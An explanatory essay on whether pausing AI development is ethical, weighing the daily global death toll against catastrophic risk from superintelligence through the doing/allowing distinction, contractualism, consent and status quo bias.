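# Known daily deaths, uncertain catastrophe and the ethics of pausing AI

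## The choice between a continuing death toll and a new risk

About 170,000 people die every day. Several technology companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task. Some people expect it to produce medicine that would prevent or postpone many of those deaths, while others expect it to kill everyone. A pause in AI development might allow time to make the technology safer, but some people might die waiting for a cure that would otherwise have reached them.

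The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claimed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowdown in AI will cause deaths. The AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would wipe out humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people now alive should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe, because they will otherwise die of age and disease.

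### The daily toll

The figure of 170,000 comes from the United Nations, which projected 62.39 million deaths for 2024, or 170,463 a day (reproduced in Statistics Times, *World death and birth rate*, 2024). Ritchie and Mathieu's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023, since updated) gives 63 million deaths for 2025. The world population was then about 8.2 billion, so roughly one person in 130 dies each year.

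Other bodies arrive at slightly different totals. The UN figure for 2023 is 61.65 million. The World Health Organization estimates 61 million in *The top 10 causes of death* (2026), and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre that estimates deaths by cause, has 60 million. These totals work out to about 164,000 to 169,000 deaths a day. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable because many countries have no working system for registering deaths, and researchers have to fill the gaps with censuses, surveys and statistical models.

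Our World in Data's *Causes of Death*, which charts the institute's estimates for 2023, attributes about 75% of deaths to noncommunicable diseases such as heart disease and cancer, about 14% to infections and about 4% to conditions of mothers and newborns. Accidents account for roughly another 4%, suicide for 1.3% and violence for less than 1%. Of 170,000 deaths a day, about 127,000 are from noncommunicable disease, 24,000 from infection and 10,000 from accidents, suicide and violence combined. The leading cause of death on WHO's list is ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply. It killed 9.5 million people in 2023, while stroke, the next on the list, killed 6.8 million.

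It is harder to say how many of these deaths are due to ageing, because "old age" is not one of the groups. Our World in Data's *Causes of death globally* (2021) points out that some specific failure always stops the body from working, even when people call the cause old age. Researchers instead identify age-related diseases. *Partial cellular reprogramming*, a review of one approach to rejuvenation, attributes more than two-thirds of all deaths to four groups of these diseases: cardiovascular disease, cancer, respiratory disease and diabetes. The age-related category overlaps with noncommunicable disease but is not identical to it. *Measuring population ageing* classified 92 of 293 causes of death and illness as age-related, including five infections and six kinds of injury. A fair estimate is that age-related disease causes between two-thirds and three-quarters of daily deaths. The problem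 is no longer limited to rich countries. *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases* (2026) found that such diseases are the greatest lifetime burden a newborn faces even in low-income countries.

Part of the toll could be prevented without new science. About 14,000 children under five died each day in 2019, according to Our World in Data, many of them from pneumonia, diarrhoea and malaria. Vaccines, rehydration treatment and basic medicines could have saved a large share of them. The toll is also changing while the world waits for superintelligence. Deaths from HIV and AIDS fell by 62% between 2000 and 2023, according to WHO. *Public health round-up* (2026) reports that noncommunicable diseases grew from 58% to 74% of all deaths over the same years. Ritchie and Mathieu expect annual deaths to keep rising for decades because the world's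 population is getting older.

### What an AI pause can mean

An AI pause is a deliberate halt or delay in developing or deploying more capable AI. Pauses can vary widely in scope.

A single developer can stop training a model, or finish one and not release it, and can reverse either decision at any time. Its rivals carry on, though, so one of them may release much the same technology a few months later. Developers can also slow down together. In September 2026, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft said they supported slower progress, but they did not agree on how to achieve it. Smaller companies objected that a joint freeze would lock in the leading companies' advantage, and four customers sued, alleging an illegal agreement to slow development.

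A government moratorium binds every company under one country's law. A legislature might, for instance, forbid training above a certain scale or require a licence for release. But the law would not bind companies abroad, and opponents of an American slowdown say that Chinese companies would overtake American ones. Bostrom also worries that if a moratorium exempts national security work, AI development may move from civilian laboratories into military ones, where the public sees less of it.

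An international ban would be an attempt to close these gaps by treaty. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, has proposed a negotiated freeze in which the United States and China stop training and releasing new models until both can ensure that leading AI cannot escape human control. Yudkowsky and Soares want a much broader global ban with no end date, which would also cover computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. Any such agreement has to deal with cheating. According to NPR, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that a deal with China would have to have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that a breach could not threaten a country's survival.

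The effects of a pause depend as much on which activities stop as on who stops them. A ban on training larger models would leave hospitals and drug companies free to use the AI they already have, while a ban on research into algorithms could restrict a lot of work in medicine. Developers could also finish a system and then wait before deploying it widely, so that researchers can study the actual system. In Bostrom's model, a short pause of this kind is often preferable.

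### Russian roulette and risky surgery

In Russian roulette, a player loads one round into a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at his own head. Bostrom cites writers who compare developing advanced AI to this game, including the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy and Stuart Russell. The comparison is forceful because the player is healthy, has little to win and could decline to play. It would be mad for him to accept a one-in-six chance of death, or even one in ten. With AI, the risk also falls on everyone else.

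Bostrom thinks this misdescribes the alternative, and he compares the choice to one facing a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months. The risk of a fatal heart attack is small on any given day, but it accumulates. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Waiting may also be sensible if a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. Waiting for the surgeon represents waiting for research that makes superintelligence safer, and the illness represents the ordinary mortality that continues in the meantime.

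The surgery comparison is the better of the two in one respect, because it includes the harm of doing nothing, which is plainly real. But Bostrom's patient has months to live, whereas the average person alive today has about 40 years left, by Bostrom's own rounded figure. The comparison suits a gravely ill 85-year-old far better than a healthy student. Bostrom accepts the general point, and says that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable.

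Both comparisons also leave out consent. The roulette player and the surgical patient gamble with their own lives, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would be gambling with the lives of everyone, including people who had never heard of it or had begged it to stop. Philosophers call exposing other people to a chance of harm "risk imposition." A driver who races through a village imposes a risk on its residents even if he hits nobody.

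The medical analogy also depends on whether the patient is each living person or the human species. Every living person will die without some extraordinary advance in medicine. It is much less clear that the species is ill at all, since there were 132 million births and 63 million deaths in 2025, and the population grew by 69 million. Bostrom would point to other dangers, such as new weapons, that might kill it.

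This difference corresponds to two views in ethics. On the person-affecting view, an effect matters morally only if it falls on someone who exists or will exist whatever we choose. On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people matter too. If a couple decide against having a child who would have had a happy life, the person-affecting view implies that nobody has lost anything, since the child never exists. The impersonal view implies that the good life the child would have had was a reason, perhaps a weak one, to have the child.

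The choice between the person-affecting and impersonal views matters most when the danger is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A terrible war from which the survivors could rebuild would not be an existential catastrophe, because the loss would not be permanent. Extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent all later generations from existing, and only the impersonal view gives that second loss its full weight. Bostrom's 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal view for later work. He notes there that his 2003 paper took the impersonal view and reached a very different conclusion, that even very long delays in technology can be worth it if they lower existential risk.

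### Three questions inside the dispute

People who argue about pausing AI are often arguing about several things at once.

Writers on pausing AI disagree about whether the daily death toll is an acceptable baseline, meaning the state of affairs against which an option's harms and benefits are measured. Someone who treats today's deaths as the normal background will count only the new dangers that AI adds. Bostrom rejects that starting point and describes the choice as one between "different risky trajectories", with no safe option among them. The disagreement reflects a suspicion of status quo bias, an unjustified preference for an option because it is the existing state of affairs. A man shows this bias if he stays on an expensive phone contract that he would never sign today, purely because he already has it. But staying is sensible if leaving would cost him more than he would save, so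 a preference for the status quo does not by itself prove bias.

They also disagree about how to compare a continuing harm with an uncertain one. Suppose a family's old boiler makes somebody ill every winter. A new boiler would end the illnesses, but engineers disagree about whether it might burn the house down. The family can count past illnesses, but it has no record of fires to consult because nobody has ever installed this model. Similarly, records of daily deaths go back decades, but there are no past superintelligences from which to estimate how often they destroy their makers.

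They also disagree about whether to judge acting and not acting alike. Many people think it is worse to push a man into a river than to fail to pull him out, and many philosophers defend this distinction between doing and allowing harm. Psychologists use the term "omission bias" for what they consider the mistake of judging harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from not acting. For example, a homeowner might refuse to fell a leaning tree because he might drop it on the neighbour's fence, even though the tree is more likely to crush the fence if he leaves it alone.

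With AI, it is not obvious whether launching or pausing counts as the action. An engineer who launches a superintelligence has acted. But companies are already building more capable systems, and a government that does nothing lets them continue, so for a legislature, pausing is the action. A reluctance to act could therefore lead someone to either support or oppose a pause.

People can oppose building superintelligence for different reasons. One person may find the daily toll intolerable and see no moral difference between causing deaths and allowing them, yet still be opposed because she thinks superintelligence has an even chance of killing everyone. More mortality statistics will do little to change her mind. Another person may think the chance is tiny but object that no company has the right to impose even a tiny chance of death on billions of people who have not agreed to it, so lower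 risk estimates may not sway him.

### The unknown share of the toll

A pause in AI development would cause only the deaths that AI would otherwise have prevented, so multiplying 170,000 deaths a day by the length of the pause doesn't give its death toll. For a one-year pause, that calculation gives about 62 million, which is the number of people who die in a year whatever happens to AI. For a particular death to be a consequence of the pause, advanced AI would have had to arrive sooner without it and yield a treatment that worked and reached that person in time. It must also be true that nobody would have found the treatment by other means, and that the AI would not have killed that person.

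Each of these steps is uncertain. Bostrom has high hopes for what superintelligence could do for medicine, but doubts that systems just short of it would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then spread across the world. He also allows that specialised AI, or medical research without AI, might produce effective anti-ageing therapies before superintelligence does. In that case a pause would lead to fewer deaths, and a longer one would be easier to justify. But a pause could also lead to more deaths than expected, because, as Bostrom warns, one meant to last a year might become a permanent ban, and the losses would continue for as long as the ban did.

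Several kinds of evidence bear on this choice. Moral argument can show what a principle implies and whether two of a person's judgements conflict, but it can't establish the probability that an AI system will kill anyone. A formal model can calculate the best time to launch, but the result is only as reliable as the numbers someone chose for it. Experiments can establish that people judge actions more harshly than omissions with the same result, but whether they are wrong to do so is a moral question. Surveys record what people believe and what they would accept, which matters for consent even where the beliefs are mistaken. Historical cases of delayed drugs or suspended research can provide real figures for the harm that waiting caused or prevented, although none involved a technology quite like AI. Finding out how capable AI systems are, and how well their makers control them, requires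 studying the systems themselves.

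## Whether a pause kills, lets die or prevents a rescue

In his manifesto, Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths "preventable by the AI that was prevented from existing" are "a form of murder" (quoted in Fortune, 2023, and 404 Media).

Murder is a kind of killing, so the charge of murder depends on whether a pause does harm or only allows it. A pause might also be like holding back a lifeguard, which is not clearly either one.

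### Doing harm and allowing it

The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm. One of the best-known cases for it comes from the philosopher Philippa Foot. A driver is racing along a narrow path to save five people from the incoming tide, and a woman on the path cannot get out of his way in time. Most people think he must not run her over, even though the five will drown if he stops.

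On Foot's account, someone does harm by starting the course of events that leads to it, or by keeping those events going when they would have stopped. Someone allows harm by failing to stop those events, or by removing an obstacle that would have stopped them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that Foot based the moral difference on two rights, one against interference and one to aid. Interfering with someone usually takes more to justify than not helping them.

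Warren Quinn gave a reason for ranking the rights this way. Suppose a man lies trapped on a road, and rescuers could save several other people by driving over him. Quinn argued that if they were permitted to do this whenever others stood to gain more than he stood to lose, his body would belong to the community rather than to him, and the community could use it up wherever that did the most good. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that the argument doesn't identify anything special about rights against interference, since one could just as well give priority to rights over the upper half of the body.

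Fiona Woollard tried to fill the gap. She argued that our bodies and belongings are our own only if other people may not damage them or demand that we always use them to help others. We therefore need both a constraint against doing harm and a permission to allow some harm. She also uses ownership to help distinguish doing harm from allowing it. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a man's house and a wall stands in its way. Someone who knocks down the wall does him harm if it belongs to him, but may only be allowing harm if it belongs to her.

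The best-known argument against the distinction comes from James Rachels. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to drown his own cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him to drown. Rachels thought Jones behaves no better than Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

Shelly Kagan attacked the distinction between killing and letting die by asking what it consists of. One natural test is whether the victim would have died if the agent had never existed. Kagan imagined a king who refuses to feed his spendthrift younger brother, who starves. Without the king, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so the test implies that the king killed him, when the king plainly let him die. Asking instead whether the victim would have died if the agent had behaved differently doesn't distinguish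 drowning a woman from watching her drown.

Kagan's challenge is more serious than Rachels's. Rachels's cases show that letting die can be as bad as killing, but not that it always is. Kagan himself rejected the inference from some cases to all, because a factor may matter in one setting and not in another. Quinn answered Rachels that killing is harder to justify than letting die, which leaves open how bad an unjustified letting die may be. He compared a citizen's right to keep out the police with his right to keep out his neighbours. The police can override the right more easily, but an unjustified police raid is at least as bad as an unjustified break-in by a neighbour. Similarly, a pause that merely let people die could still be a terrible wrong if there was no good reason for it.

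### Building, declining, forbidding and campaigning

A developer who builds a superintelligence that kills everyone has done harm. He started the events that led to the deaths, and it makes little difference that a machine did the killing. Quinn thought people can do harm through the action of an object. In his example, a passenger could stop a train before it hits a man on the track but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thought the passenger kills the man, because the train runs on the passenger's behalf.

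The developer may answer that a rival would have built the same machine. This could affect whether building it was justified, for instance if the rival was more careless, but it does not turn killing into letting die. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019, *The Paralysis Argument*) think an arms trader should refuse to sell weapons to a brutal dictator even if he knows a competitor will make the sale instead. In Howard-Snyder's example, a Gestapo officer who tortures a prisoner to death has killed the prisoner, even though a colleague would have done it at the same moment if the officer had stayed at home.

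A developer who declines to build at most lets people die, even if he has already started and must act to stop. Jeff McMahan imagined a man whose accountant, because of a misunderstanding, is about to donate a tenth of the man's income to save lives in a poor village. The man phones the accountant and stops the donation. He has acted, and people will die as a result, but he has only withheld his own help. On McMahan's account, withdrawing aid counts as merely allowing harm if you provided the aid yourself and it either needed more from you or had not yet begun to work. A company that cancels its own training run meets these conditions.

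A government that forbids other people to build AI is in a different position. In another of McMahan's cases, a man leaps from a burning building, and a firefighter puts a net beneath him and runs off to help elsewhere. The man's enemy then pulls the net away. McMahan thinks the enemy kills the man, even though he did not light the fire or push anyone, because he removed protection that someone else had provided and that would have worked without further help. A ban on AI also stops one party from helping another, and it is not a plain omission, because officials have to pass a law, inspect data centres and punish people who disobey.

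Philosophers disagree about how to classify this sort of interference. Quinn and Jonathan Bennett count every removal of a barrier as doing harm, while Samuel Rickless, building on Foot, counts it as allowing harm. Matthew Hanser puts "preventing people from being saved" in its own category. He thinks it is normally no worse than letting them die, but worse if the person who interfered did not own the resources they needed. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place it between doing and allowing harm, so that people should give up more to avoid it than to avoid merely allowing harm. Most of these views make a government ban harder to justify than a developer's refusal, because the government does not own the computers or the researchers' labour.

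Frances Kamm argued that letting someone die is easier to justify than killing him, partly because he loses only the life he would have had through your help. A patient who dies because of a ban loses life he would have had through a company's help rather than the government's, so the government cannot use this justification.

A government that permits development isn't entirely passive either. If a legislature could stop the companies but lets them continue because it wants the medicine and the tax revenue, it looks rather like Quinn's passenger. The comparison is strained where the companies are wholly private, but less so where the state funds their work or buys their systems.

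A citizen who campaigns for a ban is further from any deaths it causes, because those deaths would follow from legislators' free decisions. Quinn suggested that the distinction between doing and allowing harm might not cover harms that are remote from our actions and more directly traceable to other people's wrongdoing. The case of the arms trader shows that this can't be a general excuse. But the trader helps a dictator attack people, whereas the campaigner asks the state to protect her from a danger that somebody else would create. If a woman asks the police to stop her neighbour from testing explosives at home, we would not ordinarily hold her responsible for the loss of any useful discovery he might have made.

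### What kind of rescue a ban would block

The net in McMahan's case was in place, would have worked and endangered nobody. A medical breakthrough from superintelligence is much less certain. This uncertainty does not change whether a ban counts as killing, letting die or preventing a rescue. A woman who poisons someone's meals in small doses has killed him if he dies, even if he had a 20% chance of surviving. But uncertainty does change how much the victim can claim to have lost. If a ban deprives a dying patient of a one-in-ten chance of a cure, it takes away a tenth of what the enemy took from the man who jumped.

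The rescue also lies in the future. The government would be acting more like someone who forbids a company to invent a safety net than someone who pulls one away, and many of the people the net might have caught are healthy now. Delay alone doesn't excuse the ban, since a poison that takes ten years to work is still a poison. But other researchers might find the cure in that time, in which case the ban would not have harmed those patients.

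The danger to bystanders makes a larger difference. In Foot's case, the driver may not run over the woman on the path, so a police officer who blocked the road would not be murdering the five people on the beach, who would lose a rescue that the driver had no right to carry out. Rickless also argued that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement of the net case. A passer-by who moves the net to catch five other people seems to let one man die to save more. A government that sincerely banned AI to keep everyone alive would be much closer to that passer-by than to the enemy.

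This defence of a ban depends on how dangerous the AI is. Ordinary ambulances also endanger pedestrians when they speed, but few people want to stop them. A ban would be very hard to defend if superintelligence were about as dangerous as an ambulance, but the case for one would be strong if superintelligence had a one-in-four chance of killing everyone.

Another doubt is whether the sick have any claim to the labour that would have cured them. A patient has no grounds for complaint if a gifted biologist becomes a gardener. But a ban stops scientists who want to do the work, and the government needs a justification for that even if patients have no claim on the scientists. Similarly, if I stop a stranger from giving a beggar a coin, I need a reason, even though the beggar was never owed the coin. Timothy Hall argued that the morality of denying people resources depends largely on who has a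 right to the resource. This favours the company, which owns its computers, but owning them doesn't give it a right to endanger others with them.

Andreessen's charge of murder is therefore mistaken about most pauses. In the preceding sentence of his manifesto, he says that "any deceleration" will cost lives, which would include a company slowing its own work. If withholding your own help is murder, so is keeping money that could have bought medicine for a dying child. A government ban comes closer to killing, but murder also suggests that the killer meant the victim to die. A government trying to prevent a catastrophe would only foresee that some sick people might die sooner.

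He also applies the standard only to blocking AI. Fortune asked about the lives that AI might end, and if blocking a cure is murder, then launching a machine that kills people is much more plainly murder. His complaint is partly right, because a government can't describe a ban as leaving things alone. It would owe the people who died waiting a justification for stopping someone from trying to save them.

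### Justifying a risk to each person

Developers also owe a justification, because building a dangerous machine exposes other people to a chance of death. Contractualism, a moral theory, requires acts to be justifiable to each person separately. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf, so small complaints do not add up to a large one. In an example from Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), contractualists would save Ann from a terminal illness rather than spare any number of people a mild headache.

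Contractualism is hard for either side in the dispute over AI to rely on. One side cites the daily toll and the other cites everyone a catastrophe might kill, but a strict contractualist does not add up deaths. She compares the strongest complaint any one person has against launching with the strongest complaint any one person has against waiting.

Complaints are harder to compare when nobody knows who will be harmed. Johann Frick imagined a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. With Vaccine 1, every child survives but loses the use of one leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child an independent 0.1% chance of dying and otherwise leaves them unharmed, so we should expect about 1,000 deaths.

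Ex post contractualists judge a policy by the complaints people will have once its outcome is known. Each child has a 0.999 chance of surviving Vaccine 2, so the chance that all million survive is 0.999 to the power of a million, which is effectively zero. A child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so ex post contractualists choose Vaccine 1.

Ex ante contractualists judge a choice by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. To illustrate, Rüger considers a single child and assigns a value of 10 to a life in full health, 8 to a life with a paralysed leg and 0 to death. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 to her, and Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. A parent who cared only about this child would choose Vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. Frick concludes that we should choose it too, because we can tell each child afterwards that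 we did what was best for her given what we knew.

Frick would not accept a vaccine that was certain to fail 1,000 children whose names we knew, because those children would have no chance and we could not tell them we had acted in their interest. Rüger thinks this puts too much weight on whether we know the names. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. One box is ordinary glass, and a shot at it will kill the person inside. The other 25 are heavy glass, and shots at them will permanently scar the hostages, reducing the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. You must choose which he fires at. If you can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualism requires you to save her, since no single scar is as bad as death.

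Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque, so that any hostage might be in the ordinary one. If the villain fires at it, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of a life worth 10, an expected value of about 9.62. If he fires at the others, each hostage's expected value is about 9.52. Under ex ante contractualism, you should now let someone die to spare the others their scars. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should make this difference, and it is hard to disagree with him. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex ante and ex post contractualism*, finds problems in both approaches and proposes a synthesis that considers both the risks people face and the harms they suffer.

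On the ex ante approach, launching a superintelligence can be good for some people and bad for others. Take an 85-year-old woman with five years left and a student with 60, and suppose, for illustration, that a launch has a 10% chance of killing them both at once and otherwise gives each of them five extra years. The launch raises the old woman's expected remaining life from 5 years to 9 and lowers the student's from 60 years to 58.5. The old woman would lose 4 years by waiting and the student would lose 1.5 by launching, so ex ante contractualism favours the launch if we count only years. But the old woman's complaint against waiting is that nobody helped her, while the student's complaint against launching is that somebody endangered her. A contractualist who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing would give the student's complaint extra weight, and might therefore oppose the launch.

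The ex post approach is hard to apply to AI because the risks to different people are not independent. Vaccine 2 was almost certain to kill some children and spare the rest, and that near-certainty settled the case. A superintelligence might kill everybody or nobody, so we could not say in advance that launching it would leave anyone with a complaint about being killed. We also could not say in advance that waiting would leave anyone with a complaint about being left to die, since a launch might not have saved anyone.

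A gamble that is good for everyone beforehand may still be wrong. MacAskill and Mogensen borrow a case from Kamm in which a town considers buying an ambulance with an on-board AI. When a pedestrian is in the way and stopping would lead to the deaths of a larger number of patients inside, the AI makes it impossible to brake. Every resident might be safer overall with this ambulance, because all are equally likely to need saving. MacAskill and Mogensen still think the town must not use it, for the same reason that Foot's driver must not run over the woman on the path. If they are right, showing that superintelligence would raise everyone's life expectancy isn't enough to justify the gamble.

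People often accept risky activities on the understanding that someone will compensate the victims. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* criticises the ex ante view for its implications about such compensation. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

### Whether people must agree

One remedy would be to ask people first. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, demanded informed consent in his 2025 paper *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He repeated the demand in 2026, when he criticised Nick Bostrom for ignoring consent in his case for an early launch. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström concedes that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a blanket prohibition. He asks instead for the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population".

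A majority vote is not consent in the medical sense. If two-thirds of the patients on a ward vote to release an experimental gas through the ventilation, the rest have not agreed to breathe it. A two-thirds vote of the world's population would still leave about 2.7 billion people facing a risk they had not accepted. On Quinn's view, a person's say over his own body must be able to withstand the greater needs of others, so a vote would not be enough. Häggström asks for something closer to political authorisation, which is still much more than the companies have now and would at least take the decision away from a few executives.

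It is also unclear what would make the consent informed. A surgeon can tell a patient how many people have died in the same operation, but nobody can give voters a comparable figure for superintelligence.

Supporters of a fast launch reply that the dying never consented to delay either. If a majority votes to wait ten years, a woman with a fatal disease who voted against waiting may die because of a decision other people made for their own safety. Häggström's rule makes waiting the default, since only building requires a vote.

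But people do not normally need permission to refuse a danger. A woman with failing kidneys needs a donor's consent to take his kidney, but he does not need hers to keep it, even if she will die without it. Similarly, healthy people may refuse to risk their lives for someone else's cure. This comparison works well if the AI really is dangerous to them, and the reply about the dying is then weak. If people fear the AI but it is fairly safe, the healthy would risk little by allowing it and a ban would be more like stopping a willing donor, so the reply would be a strong objection to the ban.

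### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen think that the distinction between doing and allowing leads to absurd results when we take distant effects into account. Their argument begins with someone who drives to the supermarket for milk and slightly delays other people in traffic, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds can change which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so the trip may change who is born. The people born as a result will affect later conceptions, and some of them will cause fatal accidents. Other people who would have caused fatal accidents will never be born. Over the centuries, the trip may cause and prevent a vast number of deaths.

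MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the good and bad effects don't cancel out. In their example, you get a dollar for rolling a pair of enchanted dice. You save a life if you roll below the average, but you kill someone if you roll the average or above. Anyone who thinks harming is worse than failing to help should not roll. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that a trip to the supermarket is much the same gamble.

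MacAskill and Mogensen compare driving to buy milk with sitting motionless at home. Consider some distant event that is, as far as you can tell, equally likely whether you drive or stay. If the event is harmful, you will have done harm by driving but only allowed it by sitting still, which is a reason not to drive. If the event is beneficial, there is no equally strong reason to drive, because doing good yourself is no better than allowing it to happen. For example, if you could use a vial of medicine to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five, you should let the other person have it. The same reasoning applies to every distant event that might follow from the drive, and there are so many that the reasons against driving outweigh the benefit of getting milk. On this reasoning, you should do as little as possible for the rest of your life. MacAskill and Mogensen regard this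 conclusion as absurd, and as grounds for doubting the premises.

One response is that effects nobody can foresee do not matter morally. James Lenman defended a view like this. But it is hard to say how unlikely an effect must be before we can ignore it. Suppose you are permitted to press a button for a small benefit because the chance of killing one person falls just below the threshold. If you then learn that the button has the same chance of killing a million people, you ought to think again.

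Another response is that such a long and tangled chain of events cannot count as doing harm. Against this, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a box containing millions of mechanisms that nobody understands, with a button that will cause a man's death. Anyone who presses the button kills him, however complicated the machinery.

*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a blog post on the argument, considers the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as worse than harm that is only foreseen. The doctrine would let a shopper drive, since he does not intend any deaths. But it would not by itself explain why Foot's driver must stop, since he does not intend the woman's death either. The post also suggests that people object most strongly to harms whose victims they can see or touch. If so, the distinction may owe much of its appeal to how vivid the victim is. That would be a problem for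 both sides of the AI debate, because nobody can identify a patient whom a ban would deprive of a cure, or a person whom a superintelligence has already killed.

MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of extinction. Distant effects are then the purpose of an act rather than just an accident. This would permit campaigning against dangerous AI, but might not permit an ordinary trip to the cinema. They admit that few of their opponents will find this solution attractive.

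Charlotte Unruh (2023) offers a less demanding solution in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*. She argues that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when the behaviour raises someone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand. Driving to the shop may lead to a death in 200 years, but as far as anyone can tell it is just as likely to prevent one, so it raises nobody's risk. Her view explains why we may go shopping, but it doesn't permit a company to risk everyone's lives. The self-driving ambulance is a difficult case for her, since it lowers each resident's overall risk and still seems wrong. But of all the replies, hers keeps the most of what people ordinarily believe.

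Her test gives a fairly clear answer for the student in the earlier example, whose life expectancy falls if the company launches. It is harder to apply to the 85-year-old under a ban. The ban raises her risk of dying in the next few years compared with a world in which the company goes ahead, but leaves it unchanged compared with a world in which nobody had ever tried to build superintelligence.

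## Whether avoidable deaths are an acceptable baseline

Suppose the 85-year-old dies at 90 under a ban, and that without the ban the company would have found a treatment that kept her alive until 100. She dies at 90 whether we describe this as losing ten years or as failing to gain them.

### Losses and forgone gains

People tend to mind a loss more than a missed gain, so whoever picks the baseline can influence the decision. The philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) give an example in *The Reversal Test*. When shops charged less for cash, credit card companies lobbied for the difference to be called a "cash discount" rather than a "credit card surcharge", presumably because customers dislike paying a surcharge more than missing a discount.

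The choice of baseline can also affect how people judge deaths. In an experiment that Bostrom and Ord retell, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Among people who read this version, 72% chose the certain programme. Others read that 400 people would die under the certain programme, while the gamble offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the certain programme, although the options were the same. Describing the outcomes as deaths rather than lives saved moved the baseline from everyone dying to everyone living.

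Both sides of the AI dispute can exploit the choice of baseline. Someone who says that a pause will cause deaths is comparing it with a future in which the cures arrive on time, while someone who says that AI might save lives is comparing it with today's mortality. The baseline also changes how large the loss from a catastrophe appears. Measured against today's population, extinction would take 8.2 billion lives. Bostrom's 2026 paper starts from the fact that all those people will die anyway without superintelligence, so it counts only the years they had left as lost.

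A consequentialist, who judges choices only by their outcomes, doesn't need a baseline. She can compare how long each person would live under each policy. But anyone who thinks harming people is worse than failing to benefit them needs a baseline to tell the two apart, and statistics can't provide one. A mother who stops paying her adult son's rent takes something from him if she owed him the money; otherwise she only ends a gift. Similarly, whether a pause takes cures away from people depends partly on whether they had a claim to them.

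Some writers think it is irrational to value things as gains and losses at all. Frederic Schick questioned this in *Status Quo Basing and the Logic of Value* (1999). According to Nebel's *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), Schick holds that what we value depends on how we see an outcome, so wanting to keep a mug could differ from wanting to acquire the same mug. Nebel objects that this would excuse almost any framing effect. We need an independent account of which differences between outcomes are worth caring about, and the difference between "200 saved" and "400 dead" is surely not one of them.

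One can also measure from a baseline without approving of it. Doctors can compare the death rate under a new drug with last year's rate and still think last year's was terrible. People who treat the daily toll as normal are doing more than measuring from it.

### The dragon that ate a hundred thousand people a day

*The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2005) attacks the acceptance of avoidable deaths with a story about a giant dragon that demands ten thousand people every evening. Nobody can kill the dragon, so the kingdom learns to deliver the victims. It always sends old people, reasoning that they have at least had a few decades of life. As the dragon grows, the tribute rises to a hundred thousand people a day. The king builds a railway to carry them, employs clerks to keep the lists, and spends a seventh of the economy on the tribute.

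Eventually scientists find a material that can pierce the dragon's scales. The king loses their petition while hunting a tiger that killed one farmer. At a public hearing, his moral adviser says a short life is a blessing, and a small boy cries that he wants his granny back. The crowd sides with the boy. The scientists spend twelve years building a missile that kills the dragon, and the king asks in anguish why they started so late.

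Bostrom argues that the people in the fable have compelling moral reasons to get rid of the dragon, and that our situation with ageing is "ethically isomorphic" to theirs, meaning it has the same moral structure. He concludes that we have compelling moral reasons to get rid of ageing. He wants people to have more years of health, and thinks extra years of sickness would be pointless. He puts deaths from ageing at about 70 a minute, or roughly 100,000 a day, the same as the dragon's final tribute.

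Nobody is likely to defend the dragon, so the argument depends on whether ageing is comparable to it. One might object that ageing, unlike a dragon, is part of how human bodies work. But cancer also comes from the workings of the body, and few people consider that a reason to leave it untreated. Overpopulation is a better objection. Bostrom suggests that people might respond to it by having fewer children, using resources more efficiently or settling in space.

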